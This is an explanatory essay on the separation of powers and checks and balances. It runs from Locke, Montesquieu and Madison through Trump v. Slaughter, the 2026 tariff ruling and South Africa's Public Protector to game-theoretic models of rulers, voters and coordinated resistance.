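1. Separate bodies: the state has a legislature, an executive and a judiciary.
2. Separate functions: the legislature only makes laws, the executive only carries them out, and the judiciary only applies them to particular disputes.
3. Separate persons: nobody belongs to more than one of these bodies.

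A state can have some of these elements without the others. If the same twenty men sat in the assembly, the council and the court, the state would have separate bodies without separate members. If an assembly that shared no members with the other bodies passed a law convicting a named man of treason, as the English Parliament sometimes did, it would be doing the work of a court.

Vile uses the pure doctrine as a benchmark, since few people have ever held it and fewer states have practised it. Its main weakness, he notes, is that no branch has any power over the others, so the theory doesn't explain who would stop a branch that took over another's functions.

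The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues in *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice* (2013) that separating the functions of government is valuable even apart from spreading power around. The state cannot act against someone, even if officials are angry with him, until legislators have laid down a general rule and a court has found that he broke it.

### Locke and Montesquieu on joined powers

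Locke gave the classic reason for separating powers in section 143 of the *Second Treatise of Government*. People who both make and execute the laws may exempt themselves from them and shape them to their own advantage. He therefore wanted an assembly whose members would meet, legislate and then go home, where they would be subject to the laws they had passed. Members who can't exempt themselves from a harsh tax, for example, have more reason to consider it carefully before voting for it.

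Waldron points out that this protection is imperfect. A fanatic may gladly live under his own oppressive law, and legislators can write a law that burdens only a race or sex they do not belong to. Legislators and officials from the same party can also do each other favours.

Locke wanted to separate only some powers. He put foreign affairs in the same hands as the execution of the laws, because both require force and dividing its command would risk disorder. He said little about judges as a separate branch. Montesquieu, in *The Spirit of the Laws*, made them a third branch alongside the legislature and the executive. He started by presuming that rulers cannot be trusted, writing that everyone who has power is apt to abuse it and that even virtue needs limits. He defined political liberty as the peace of mind that comes from feeling safe, which requires a government under which nobody needs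 to fear anybody else. He thought joining any two of the powers would destroy this liberty.

| Powers in the same hands | The danger Montesquieu saw | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Making and executing laws | Rulers pass tyrannical laws in order to execute them tyrannically | Ministers design a tax to ruin their opponents, then collect it |
| Making laws and judging | Life and liberty depend on arbitrary decisions, because the judge is also the legislator | An assembly widens the definition of treason during a trial |
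| Executing laws and judging | The judge may act with the violence of an oppressor | The officer who arrested a man decides whether he is guilty |

Montesquieu wrote that all would be lost if one person or body held the legislative, executive and judicial powers. His examples were the Turkish sultan and the Italian republics, where informers could drop written accusations into a carved lion's mouth at any hour. Venice did have separate bodies for the three powers, but Montesquieu objected that they all drew their members from the same nobility and so amounted almost to one power, a problem that the city's elaborate procedure for electing its doge did not address.

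Waldron complains that Montesquieu's justifications are mostly tautologies. Saying that a judge who makes laws would be a legislator doesn't explain why a judge shouldn't make laws. Locke supplies much of the missing reason by arguing that someone who both makes and applies a rule can spare his friends and aim it at his enemies.

Montesquieu thought some of the three combinations were worse in practice than others. Most European kings both made and executed the laws, but he thought their governments were moderate because they left judging to their subjects. He also departed from the pure doctrine by wanting the executive to have a veto over legislation, though he gave judges no comparable power. In *Montesquieu and the Separation of Powers*, Vile notes that this differed greatly from the role of the American courts, which were striking down laws 55 years later.

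### Virginia, Pennsylvania and the parchment barrier

Virginia wrote the separation of powers into its constitution in 1776. The legislative, executive and judicial departments were to be "separate and distinct", and nobody except a county justice could serve in two of them at once. But the assembly elected the governor every year and also chose the council whose advice he needed before he could act.

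Thomas Jefferson, who governed Virginia from 1779 to 1781, thought the state's constitution concentrated power in the legislature. In his *Notes on the State of Virginia* he wrote that 173 despots, the number of legislators, would surely be as oppressive as one. He complained that the assembly had decided disputes about private rights that belonged in court and was getting used to directing the executive. Jefferson had a grievance against the assembly, which had ordered an inquiry into his conduct as governor before clearing him. Still, a governor who owed his job to the assembly would find it hard to refuse its instructions.

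Pennsylvania is a better test of the separation of powers than Virginia, whose failure might show only that it hadn't separated them properly. Vile counts Pennsylvania's 1776 constitution among the extreme examples of the doctrine. Voters elected the executive council directly, and members of the assembly could not sit on it. The constitution also had voters elect a Council of Censors every seven years to check whether the other bodies had followed it. The censors met in 1783 and 1784 and found breaches by both the executive and the assembly. They reported that the assembly had violated the right to trial by jury, changed judges' salaries that the constitution had fixed, and taken over cases that belonged to the courts.

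Madison used Virginia and Pennsylvania as evidence in *Federalist 48* (February 1788). He argued that most of the framers of the state constitutions had marked the boundaries between departments on paper and relied on these "parchment barriers" to hold. Meanwhile, legislatures were drawing all power into their "impetuous vortex". He reasoned that a legislature controls the money, including much of what other officials earn, and that its powers are so broad that it can easily disguise an encroachment as ordinary lawmaking.

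The evidence from Pennsylvania has some weaknesses. Madison admitted that the war explained some of the breaches, and in a later paper he wrote that the censors were bitterly divided by party and that several of them were judging governments in which they had served. But the censors could declare that the assembly had broken the constitution without having any power to stop it, and Madison also observed that their findings seemed to have changed nothing.

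In *Federalist* No. 47, Madison called the accumulation of all three powers in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny". Critics had complained that the proposed Constitution mixed the powers, for instance by giving the Senate a role in appointments and treaties. The Heritage Foundation's *A Note on the Separation of Powers* summarizes Madison's reply that Montesquieu had never wanted the branches to be completely separate, and that separation would last only if each branch had some means of resisting the others.

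### Why parliamentary government can be free

Montesquieu predicted that liberty would end if there were no monarch and a group of people chosen from the legislature held the executive power. Britain is now governed in nearly this way. The monarch has become a figurehead, and ministers sit in Parliament, lead its majority and propose most of its laws. Until a reform in 2005, the Lord Chancellor was a cabinet minister who also presided over the House of Lords and could sit as a judge. Britain was nevertheless a free country by most people's standards, as are many others with parliamentary governments.

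One explanation is that parliamentary states keep more separation than they seem to. Vile describes their system as a partial separation of persons, in which only some people belong to both branches. British law allows at most 95 ministers to sit and vote in a House of Commons of 650 members. The other members can dismiss the government, so a prime minister is easier to remove than a president with a fixed term. Locke had already accepted that a legislature could replace an executive who had no share in making the laws.

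Montesquieu's remark about European kings suggests that independent courts matter even more. Ministers who control the legislature can pass a bad law, but if the courts are independent, they can't decide who has broken it. The danger is greater when they can also choose the judges. After Hungary's governing party won two thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, it lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62. This forced out more than 200 judges and let the government's side influence who replaced them.

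Parliamentary government therefore counts against the claim that a free state must separate its legislature from its executive, but not against the claim that it needs separate courts. Parliamentary and presidential systems also differ less when one party controls both the presidency and the legislature, since its members may then act together even though the constitution separates their offices.

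### Agencies that make, apply and judge rules

The United States Federal Trade Commission issues binding rules, investigates firms that may have broken them and judges some of those cases itself. In 1935 the Supreme Court called these tasks "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", and on that basis it let Congress protect the commissioners from dismissal. The five commissioners served seven-year terms, and a president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

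Donald Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners in March 2025 without claiming any of those grounds, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her in *Trump v. Slaughter*, striking down the protection and overruling the 1935 decision by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who can answer to the people for it only if he can dismiss those who exercise it for him. He pointed to the state governors after 1776, who were too weak to stop their legislatures from encroaching on their power, and to Hamilton's argument that when several people share executive power, nobody knows whom to blame.

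The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) summarizes the dissent, in which Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that the Constitution does not specifically address removal and that independent agencies date back to 1887. Similar protections against removal at dozens of other agencies now look precarious. Law professor Gillian Metzger told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that some of the majority's language was broad enough to threaten civil servants too.

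The Court treated the Federal Reserve, the central bank, differently in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day. It upheld the governors' protection from dismissal without cause, citing what it called the bank's distinct historical tradition. The ruling on Lisa Cook herself was narrow. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the Court found the administration had not let her argue her case before firing her. Texas Standard reported that the vote was 5–4 and that she could stay in office while the lower courts dealt with her suit.

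The *Slaughter* decision formally separates the branches more clearly, but the FTC still makes rules, enforces them and judges cases. A president who wants to punish a company can now dismiss commissioners who refuse to help at any of those stages. The Court answers that unelected commissioners can abuse power too, and that those who don't answer to the president may serve Congress instead. This applies the presumption of untrustworthiness fairly. But a designer worried about the worst case has more to fear from a bad president, who could do harm in every agency at once, than from a bad commissioner, who is limited to one field and needs colleagues' votes. Courts outside the agencies remain the main protection against such abuse.

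Congress might have given the agencies less power if it had known that presidents would control them. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the decision, noted that taking the power back may require a majority large enough to override a veto. The Congressional Research Service suggests other safeguards, such as requiring the votes of more than a bare majority of commissioners for an agency to act. If a five-seat commission needed four votes and no party could hold more than three seats, a president who fired the minority members could stop the agency from acting but couldn't use it against anyone.

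Some scholars doubt that the three functions are distinct enough to settle such disputes. *Beyond Powers and Branches in Separation of Powers Law* argues that attempts to identify and separate them fail in exactly the cases people contest. Madison had conceded in *Federalist* No. 37 that nobody had yet defined the three with enough certainty. It is often easier to answer Locke's question of whether the people who apply a rule can use it to protect themselves.

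### Electoral, audit and anti-corruption bodies

Running an election mostly means carrying out the law, so under the pure doctrine it belongs to the executive. But then a president seeking re-election would supervise the count. Auditing public money and investigating ministers for corruption raise the same problem. In "The New Separation of Powers" (2000), Bruce Ackerman argued that new democracies should not copy the American model. He preferred a parliamentary government limited by a constitutional court and by independent bodies, including an "integrity branch" to investigate corruption.

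South Africa's 1996 constitution creates several such bodies, including an electoral commission, an auditor-general and a Public Protector, who investigates misconduct in government. The Public Protector serves a single seven-year term. Parliament can remove her early only for misconduct, incapacity or incompetence, and only by a two-thirds vote.

In 2014 South Africa's Public Protector, Thuli Madonsela, found that President Jacob Zuma had improperly benefited from public spending on his private home, and told him to repay part of it. The National Assembly, which Zuma's party controlled, passed a resolution clearing him. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2016 that Madonsela's instructions were binding unless a court set them aside, and Zuma paid. Pennsylvania's Council of Censors had also reported on breaches of the constitution, but it had no court to enforce its findings.

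An earlier anti-corruption unit, the Scorpions, had investigated Zuma before he became president. Only an ordinary law protected it, and in 2008 his party used its majority in parliament to abolish the unit. In 2011, two years after the Scorpions were gone, the Constitutional Court ruled that the state must have an anti-corruption unit with enough independence to do its work.

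## Checks and balances

A check gives one branch of government a part in work that the separation of powers assigns to another. An American president who vetoes a bill takes part in lawmaking, and senators who reject a cabinet nominee take part in running the executive. Both checks block an act in advance. Other checks let a branch review an act afterwards, as when a court strikes down a law, or punish the person responsible, as when a legislature impeaches a judge.

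The difference between pure separation of powers and checks and balances matters when one body abuses its power. Suppose an assembly passes a law that postpones the next election by ten years. Under pure separation, making laws is the assembly's job, so the executive must carry this one out. With checks, a president could veto the law, a second chamber could reject it, or a court could annul it.

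### Means and motives in *The Federalist 51*

In *The Federalist 51*, published on 6 February 1788, Madison argued that the main safeguard against one department gathering all the power was to give the officials in each department "the necessary constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist the others.

A check fails if the body meant to apply it lacks either the means or the motive. Pennsylvania's Council of Censors lacked the means, since it could only report breaches of the constitution. A legislature whose members owe their seats to the president can refuse his budget or impeach him, but its members have little motive to do so.

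Madison wanted each branch of government to have as little say as possible in appointing or paying the members of the others. He made an exception for appointing judges, because the work needs unusual skills and he thought judges with permanent tenure would soon stop feeling dependent on whoever had appointed them. He also relied on ambition, expecting officials to defend the powers of their office if their own interests depended on those powers.

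Madison did not think the departments could be equally strong. The legislature is naturally the strongest in a republic, so he wanted to divide it into two chambers, elected in different ways, and to strengthen the executive. An absolute veto seemed the obvious way to strengthen the executive, but he feared that a president would be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. He suggested linking the executive to the weaker chamber of the legislature instead. The Constitution has something like this, since overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, and a president can therefore sustain one with the support of just over a third of the Senate.

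The weaker half of Madison's argument is his claim that officials will be motivated to defend their branch's powers. A president has the powers of his office to himself, so he gains a great deal by defending them. A senator has only one vote in a hundred. If she defends the Senate against a president of her own party, all the senators share the benefit, but she alone may lose her party's support at the next election. Her interest in the Senate's power is small, and Madison did not show that it would outweigh her other interests. Ambition can also lead to bad checks as well as good ones, because a senator who wants to humiliate a president can block a useful treaty as easily as a corrupt appointment.

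### The arithmetic of joint approval

The simplest check is to require several people to approve an act. Suppose that an official deciding alone has a 10 per cent chance of approving an abuse and a 10 per cent chance of refusing a proper act. The table shows what happens when five such officials decide independently.

| Approvals needed, out of five | Abuses that get through | Proper acts blocked |
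|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring approval from three of five officials makes both kinds of mistake, allowing abuses and blocking proper acts, less than a tenth as common as they would be with one official. Requiring unanimity nearly eliminates abuse but blocks about two in five proper acts. If 90 of every 100 proposals are proper and 10 are abusive, moving from three approvals to five blocks about 36 more proper acts and prevents, on average, fewer than 0.1 more abuses. The stricter rule is therefore worthwhile only if an abuse does at least about 420 times as much harm as the loss of a proper act. A state might require unanimity for launching nuclear weapons, but hardly for repairing roads.

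These results depend on the officials deciding independently. If all five follow one patron, there is only one decision, and 10 per cent of abuses get through again. Under the rule of three in five, a patron who controls just three officials has the same effect, and two officials who always vote together raise the share of abuses that get through from 0.9 to 2.8 per cent. Unanimity is harder to defeat this way, since only 0.1 per cent of abuses get through if three officials follow a patron and two remain independent. Officials can also make the same mistake without a patron, for instance because they all read the same misleading report.

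Majority rule does not help if most officials are bad. If each of five officials independently has a 60 per cent chance of approving an abuse, a majority will approve it about 68 per cent of the time, which is worse than leaving the decision to one official. Hume made a similar point about a senate with 51 selfish members out of 100.

### Why opposed interests matter

The joint-approval calculation takes officials' behaviour as given. In *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*, Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997) ask how institutions change the behaviour of officials who are all self-interested. They treat a constitution as an incomplete contract, which assigns the power to decide but can't specify every decision in advance. Their model shows when dividing power helps, given that elections only partly discipline officials. The simplified version here uses illustrative figures.

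Suppose a state raises 100 a year and a single ruler could take all of it. Voters can see what he takes, but all they can do is dismiss him. He values money next year at 90 per cent of the same sum this year. If he takes everything, he gets 100 once and loses office. If voters re-elect him as long as he takes no more than *r* a year, taking *r* every year is worth *r* + 0.9*r* + 0.81*r* and so on, or 10*r* in total. He will hold back only if 10*r* is at least 100, so voters have to let him take at least 10 a year. If they threatened to dismiss him for taking anything, he would take the whole 100 immediately.

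In general, voters must tolerate the ruler taking a share of 1 − *δ*, where *δ* is the weight he gives to next year. A ruler who expects to lose office soon anyway might have a *δ* of 0.5, and voters would then have to let him take half. Persson's lecture notes, *Political Economics II* (2020), reach the same conclusion with a slightly different model, in which a ruler takes less when staying in office is worth more to him.

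Suppose that two bodies can each draw on the treasury without the other's consent. Each takes *s* a year, and either could take everything the other leaves, which is 100 − *s*, and then lose office. Each holds back only if 10*s* is at least 100 − *s*, so *s* must be at least about 9.1. Together they take about 18, nearly twice as much as the single ruler, because voters have to give both bodies a reason not to empty the treasury. *Separation of powers and accountability*, a companion paper by the same three economists, treats this as a common-pool problem, like fishermen each taking too much from a shared lake.

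Officials take less for themselves when separate bodies must agree and have opposed interests. *The trade-off between governance and checks and balances* (Forteza and Pereyra, 2017) uses a simple version of this arrangement, in which the executive sets the total that officials may take and the legislature then divides it. The executive expects the legislature to keep everything and gains nothing from enriching a rival, so it sets the total at zero. This works even if neither body is honest. Persson and colleagues add that such conflict also helps inform voters. For example, a legislature that wants to cut a ministry's budget has a reason to reveal that the ministry overpaid for its new offices.

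Zero is an extreme result, and collusion would undo it. The executive could set a high total in return for half the money. If the two bodies could trust each other to keep this bargain, they would act as one ruler, and voters would again have to let them take 10 a year.

Adding officials does not help much unless their interests are opposed. Acemoglu (2022), in *Economic Policy under Representative Democracy*, presents a later version of the model with three legislators from three districts. One proposes a budget and needs one more vote. Voters in the other two districts compete to have their legislator included, lowering their demands until all they get for their taxes is the public services everyone receives. With *δ* at 0.9, the legislators take about 14 per cent of the revenue, more than the single ruler did.

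Checks can also reduce spending that voters want. Persson, Roland and Tabellini (2000), in *Comparative Politics and Public Finance*, compare a presidential system with a parliamentary one, which separates powers less. In their model, the presidential system limits how much politicians take for themselves, but it also provides too little of the public goods that benefit everyone and directs more money to powerful minorities. These results depend on the assumptions that politicians are selfish and voters coordinate well, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than their size.

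### Parties that unite the branches

Political parties can give officials in different branches the same interests. In "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" (2006), the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that the main competition in American government is between parties. NYU Law's *A Theory of Government Reenvisioned* contrasts their view with the usual picture of competition between the executive, legislature and courts. When one party holds the presidency and both chambers of Congress, its legislators have the constitutional means to stop the president but may want him to succeed.

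Madison hoped that a country as large as the United States would contain so many interests that a majority would seldom unite for an unjust purpose. National parties, however, exist largely to unite such interests. The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) describes "situational constitutionalists", members of Congress who defend the limits on a president only when it suits them, as a sign of breakdown.

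One reply is that parties strengthen checks when different parties hold different branches. An opposition party that controls one chamber has a much stronger motive to investigate a president than senators would have from pride in the Senate alone. It also has a motive to block his good proposals, but it does at least scrutinize him. When one party controls every branch, a constitution can preserve some of this scrutiny by giving powers directly to the minority. In Germany, for example, a quarter of the members of the Bundestag, the lower house, can force it to set up a committee of inquiry.

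Levinson and Pildes seem right that the strength of a legislative check depends heavily on the last election. This is a problem for worst-case design, because a demagogue popular enough to be dangerous is likely to bring a friendly majority into the legislature with him. Checks by judges with permanent posts, or by regional governments with their own voters, are less vulnerable to this.

### Voters who remove checks

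Voters sometimes remove checks and balances, which is puzzling if checks protect them. In December 1999, 72 per cent of those voting in Venezuela approved a constitution that abolished one chamber of the legislature and moved some of its powers to President Hugo Chávez. Ecuadorians approved a similar constitution for Rafael Correa in 2008 with 64 per cent of the vote, and in 2009, 61 per cent of Bolivian voters approved a constitution that strengthened Evo Morales's powers.

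Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2013), in *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?*, argue that it can be rational for voters to remove checks on a president. A president who can take little for himself is cheap to bribe, so a rich elite can pay him to drop policies that would help the poor. An unchecked president already gets most of what he wants, so bribing him costs far more. Suppose a president could redistribute 50 to the poor. Without checks, he steals 20 and they receive 30. With checks, he can steal nothing, so they receive 50 unless the rich bribe him, in which case they receive nothing. On these illustrative figures, poor voters do better on average without checks if the chance of a bribe exceeds 40 per cent.

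Acemoglu and colleagues used a 2008 survey in 18 Latin American countries as evidence. Poorer people and supporters of redistribution were more likely to accept a president closing the legislature in countries where the researchers judged that the elite had more control over politics than in countries with stronger democracies. This fits the theory but does not show that voters reasoned this way. One method of identifying countries with more elite control was to check whether they had held referendums or passed reforms that strengthened the president, which assumes part of what the evidence is supposed to show. Acemoglu and colleagues also acknowledge that the presidents' speeches did not explicitly make the argument about bribes.

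Forteza and Pereyra object that the theory does not explain the 1990s, when Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Carlos Menem in Argentina weakened checks in order to pass pro-market reforms. The elite supported many of those reforms and had no reason to bribe anyone to stop them. In Forteza and Pereyra's model, voters remove checks because they think the legislature is blocking a reform the country needs. The president knows whether the reform is needed, but voters don't. If they count a wrong policy as a loss of 1 and expect to lose another 0.4 to theft by an unchecked president, they will give him special powers once they are more than 70 per cent sure that the reform is needed. A president who badly wants the reform, or the money, may say that it is needed whether or not it is. Even voters who ignore what he says might grant the powers if they were already sure enough that the country needs the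 reform.

Both explanations are plausible, and they pose a serious problem for constitutional designers, because a check that regularly blocks popular reforms may not survive. But voters in both models know roughly how much an unchecked president will take. In practice, he may use his new powers to take more or to weaken the next election. A president can also obtain temporary powers more than once. Chávez obtained the right to rule by decree for a year in 2000, and for 18 months in both 2007 and December 2010. Requiring two votes a few years apart, with an election in between, would let voters remove a harmful check while giving them time to learn more about the person who wants it gone.

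### Vetoes and deadlock

A veto can stop a good policy as well as a bad one. Nzelibe and Stephenson (2010), in *Complementary Constraints*, nevertheless doubt that adding a veto must reduce the amount of change. Suppose voters suspect a president of being too fond of military intervention. If he acts alone, they will blame him heavily for a failure and give him little credit for a success, which may deter him even from an intervention they would want. If Congress has to approve, voters know that it will stop some of his worst ideas, so they can punish failure less harshly, and he has less reason to hold back.

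*Political Accountability Under Alternative Institutional Regimes* (Stephenson and Nzelibe, 2010) shows formally that adding another veto need not change the likelihood of reform. Suppose a president acting alone would attempt four of ten possible policies. If he proposes six when he needs approval from Congress, and Congress rejects two, four still go ahead. The argument requires voters to know who supported each policy, and they may lose track as more bodies join the decision.

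Nzelibe and Stephenson think voters may do best when a president can choose whether to ask Congress for approval. Voters can then consider whether he asked when they judge him, and judge Congress on its answer. This could work well with honest presidents who worry about making mistakes. It is a poor safeguard against the worst ruler, who would not ask and may not care about the next election if he expects to control it.

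How much harm deadlock does also depends on what happens by default. Persson contrasts a rule under which the government closes if no budget passes with one under which last year's budget continues. Closure gives legislators a strong reason to agree, but it also gives more power to whoever proposes the budget, since the others may accept a bad one to avoid having none. Continuing last year's budget makes a veto much less dangerous, but it provides no extra money when a state suddenly faces a war or an epidemic, so legislatures are tempted to hand over powers in advance.

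### The American tariff dispute of 2025–26

The dispute over Donald Trump's tariffs involved one of these emergency powers. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, but in 2025 Trump declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and claimed that a 1977 law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, let him impose tariffs in response. The American Society of International Law reports that the tariffs included a 10 per cent baseline on imports from all trading partners and rates of up to 145 per cent on some Chinese goods.

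Congress did not stop President Trump's emergency tariffs. A 1976 law originally let Congress end an emergency by a vote of both chambers, without the president's consent. The Supreme Court ruled such legislative vetoes unconstitutional in 1983, and since 1985 a president has been able to veto a resolution ending his own emergency, so Congress needs a two-thirds majority in each chamber to overrule him. Party loyalty also made Congress less willing to act. In October 2025 the Senate passed three resolutions against the tariffs with a few Republican votes, but Republican leaders in the House had used its procedural rules to prevent votes on such resolutions there.

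*Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs* (Hickey, 2026) reports that on 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held, six to three, that the 1977 law does not authorize tariffs. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the decision depended on the difference between regulating imports and taxing them. Two of the three justices Trump had appointed joined the majority. Their votes fit Madison's expectation that permanent tenure would end judges' dependence on whoever appointed them, though one case can't establish it.

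Even this check was slow. A trade court ruled against the tariffs on 28 May 2025, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the lower courts put their decisions on hold until the Supreme Court ruled, so importers kept paying for almost nine months. The courts also could not have acted unless someone sued. The firms that did, including the educational toy company Learning Resources, had a lot of their own money at stake. An abuse that cost everyone a little, or that hurt only people too frightened to sue, might never have reached a judge.

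Congress set a stricter limit in Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets a president impose an import surcharge of up to 15 per cent to deal with serious balance-of-payments problems. The surcharge expires after 150 days unless Congress extends it. If Congress is too divided to act, the surcharge lapses, whereas measures under the emergency laws stay in force. Section 122 is therefore a better check on a president whose party won't oppose him, unless he can declare a new surcharge as soon as the old one expires.

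## What makes rulers obey constitutional limits

A Supreme Court ruling against a president takes effect only if people who could ignore it choose to follow it. Hamilton admitted in *Federalist* No. 78 that judges control neither the army nor public money and depend on the executive even to carry out their judgments. The customs officers who collect American tariffs, for example, work for the president, not the Supreme Court.

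Appointing someone to enforce limits on a ruler raises the same problem with the enforcer. If judges enforce the limits on a president, someone has to stop the judges from selling their verdicts. A legislature could impeach them, but then someone must watch the legislature, and voters can do that only if honest officials count their votes. The Roman satirist Juvenal asked who would guard the guards, though he was writing about husbands who lock up their wives. Hobbes took this regress to show that nobody can limit a sovereign.

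The regress ends if some people keep the rule because they would lose by breaking it. Drivers stay on one side of the road even without police around, since a driver who switches alone will crash. A constitutional limit is likewise self-enforcing when a ruler obeys it because he would lose more than he would gain by breaking it. Hume's House of Commons was an early example, because its members' own interests restrained it when nobody outside could. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, argued that democracy is stable only if officials have such an interest in respecting its limits. Officials usually have this interest because they fear that citizens will resist, but citizens find it hard to resist together.

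### A ruler and two groups

Weingast's game has a ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B. The ruler can violate the rights of both groups, one group or neither. Each group then decides whether to resist, without knowing what the other will do. A group loses something by resisting, and a violation fails only if both groups resist.

The payoffs here come from a version of the game in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012). The victim of a violation loses 6, but the ruler gains only 3 because half of what he takes is wasted. If he attacks one group, he gives 1 of his 3 to the other to keep it on his side. In the table, resisting reduces a group's payoff by 1, and all payoffs are measured relative to the ruler leaving everyone alone.

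| The ruler | Who resists | Ruler | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks both | Nobody | +6 | −6 | −6 |
| Attacks both | Only A | +6 | −7 | −6 |
| Attacks both | A and B | Fails | −1 | −1 |
| Attacks A and pays B | Nobody | +2 | −6 | +1 |
| Attacks A and pays B | Only A | +2 | −7 | +1 |
| Attacks A and pays B | Only B | +2 | −6 | 0 |
| Attacks A and pays B | A and B | Fails | −1 | −1 |

If the ruler attacks both groups, each does best to do what it expects the other to do. Submitting loses a group 6 whatever the other does. Resisting loses it 1 if the other group also resists and 7 if it resists alone.

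If the ruler attacks only group A, group B always does better by staying out. A knows this and gives up too. When the groups play only once, a ruler can therefore safely rob one of them with the other's help.

Weingast's solution depends on the groups meeting the ruler again and again. Suppose each group resists every violation, including violations of the other's rights, as long as the other has always done the same. If either group ever fails to resist, cooperation ends and the ruler robs both of them from then on. When the ruler attacks A, B now has to choose between a small gain and its own safety. By helping, it loses 1 instead of gaining 1, so help costs it 2. By staying out, it loses 6 in every later round. If *δ* is the weight B gives to the next round, B should help when

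6*δ* / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 2,

which holds whenever *δ* is at least 1/4. Even fairly short-sighted groups would meet that condition. A ruler who expects them to resist together will leave both alone.

Tyranny is just as stable in the same society. If each group expects the other to submit, neither can gain by resisting alone, and the ruler has no reason to stop. The payoffs are the same in both cases, and only the groups' expectations of each other differ. This may help explain why a constitution that works in one country can fail in another. Argentina's constitution of 1853 closely followed the American one, yet the country's army overthrew the government six times between 1930 and 1976, though the two countries also differed in many other ways.

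### Why a written rule helps people resist together

The more a group stands to lose by resisting alone, the more confident it must be that the other group will help. With the figures in the table, if the ruler attacks both groups, each should resist if the chance of the other's help is above one in six. But tyrants often punish isolated rebels severely. If failed resistance left a group worse off by 30 instead of 1, it would need to be about 86 per cent sure of help.

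People can seldom be that sure of each other's support when a limit is unclear. If Regina's subjects split evenly over whether her Sunday closing of shops breaks the ban on religious laws, someone who is certain that it does can still count on only half of the others, and so does not act. If the constitution instead barred her from closing shops on any day of the week, everybody would recognize the breach and, just as importantly, know that everybody else did too. People can therefore use a constitutional text to choose the same moment to act, even though Madison was right that the text cannot stop a ruler by itself.

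Weingast applied his argument to England's revolution of 1688. In the early 1680s Charles II revoked many towns' charters to drive his opponents, the Whigs, out of local office. The Tories gained from this and supported him. His brother James II then turned on the Tories as well. In 1688 leading Whigs and Tories invited William of Orange to invade, many of James's officers deserted, and James fled. The Bill of Rights of 1689 listed the royal acts that both parties considered unlawful, so a later king would have found it harder to set one party against the other.

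### Divide and rule in the laboratory

Cason and Mui tested repeated versions of the game on 378 people, mostly students. Leaders soon learned not to attack both of the other players, who resisted together 69 per cent of the time when leaders tried this in the first ten rounds. Attacking one player and paying the other worked much better. Without communication, leaders did this at least half the time, even when they faced the same two players repeatedly.

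Weingast's solution does not account for a ruler's ability to also punish people for what they did in earlier rounds. Among the games of eight rounds in which the leader kept attacking, there were nine where only the paid-off player had resisted in the first round. In eight of those nine, the leader attacked that player next. The threat of such punishment can silence even people who dislike what the ruler is doing.

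Resistance became more common when the experimenters hid the two players' identities from the leader, who then couldn't single out the one who had helped. Private messages also increased resistance, especially when the paid-off player announced a plan to resist. Leaders who can read such messages use them to pick their targets. The secret ballot and private correspondence may therefore help citizens enforce a constitution, as well as protecting individual voters and writers.

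In a later experiment, Cason and Mui found the same rates of attack and resistance when small groups made each decision. Players risked only a few dollars, while dissidents can risk prison, so we can infer little about real states from the percentages. But the leaders' tactic is realistic. Economists have described Mobutu, the long-time ruler of the Congo, as using it to rob his country without effective resistance.

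### Why a despot needs the good opinion of his guards

In the game, the ruler can rob a group by himself, but a real ruler needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse. Étienne de La Boétie's *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* (trans. Harry Kurz, 1942), written around 1550, gives the classic account of this dependence. La Boétie observed that a tyrant has only two eyes, two hands and one body, and that his subjects lend him the eyes that spy on them and the hands that beat them. "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed," he wrote, arguing that the tyrant would fall without being attacked once his subjects stopped supporting him.

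A thousand people may all want to be free of a tyrant, and each may still be right to pay his tax, because a peasant who refuses alone faces the collector and the soldiers without help from the other 999. La Boétie thought that a thousand people who put up with one man must lack the desire to be free, since cowardice couldn't explain it, but this seems unfair to them.

The last part of the essay gives a better explanation. La Boétie describes a chain of people who profit from the tyranny. Five or six favourites have the tyrant's ear, six hundred people profit under them, and those six hundred place six thousand more in charge of provinces and money. Almost as many people end up gaining from tyranny as would gain from liberty. He also notices a weakness in the chain, which is that the favourites can never trust a master who is bound by nothing. He claims that the guards of Roman emperors had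 killed more emperors than they had saved.

Hume reached a similar conclusion in "Of the First Principles of Government". He argued that because the governed always have force on their side, rulers have only opinion to support them. Hume allowed that a sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but said such a ruler still had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". By opinion he meant people's beliefs about whether the government was useful and who had a right to power and property.

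Hume thought that even fear of a ruler depended on opinion, because one man can overpower only a few others by himself. People fear a tyrant because they believe that others will obey him, and those others may obey for the same reason. Such a government can look unshakeable and then collapse within days if people start to doubt one another's obedience.

A ruler may accept limits to keep his supporters. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, starts from a leader's temptation to cheat the people who helped him to power. If he can cheat them one at a time, few will risk their lives for him. He can recruit more supporters by creating a court where they meet and can overthrow him if he cheats any of them. This explains how limits can begin among selfish people, although these limits protect only the ruler's supporters.

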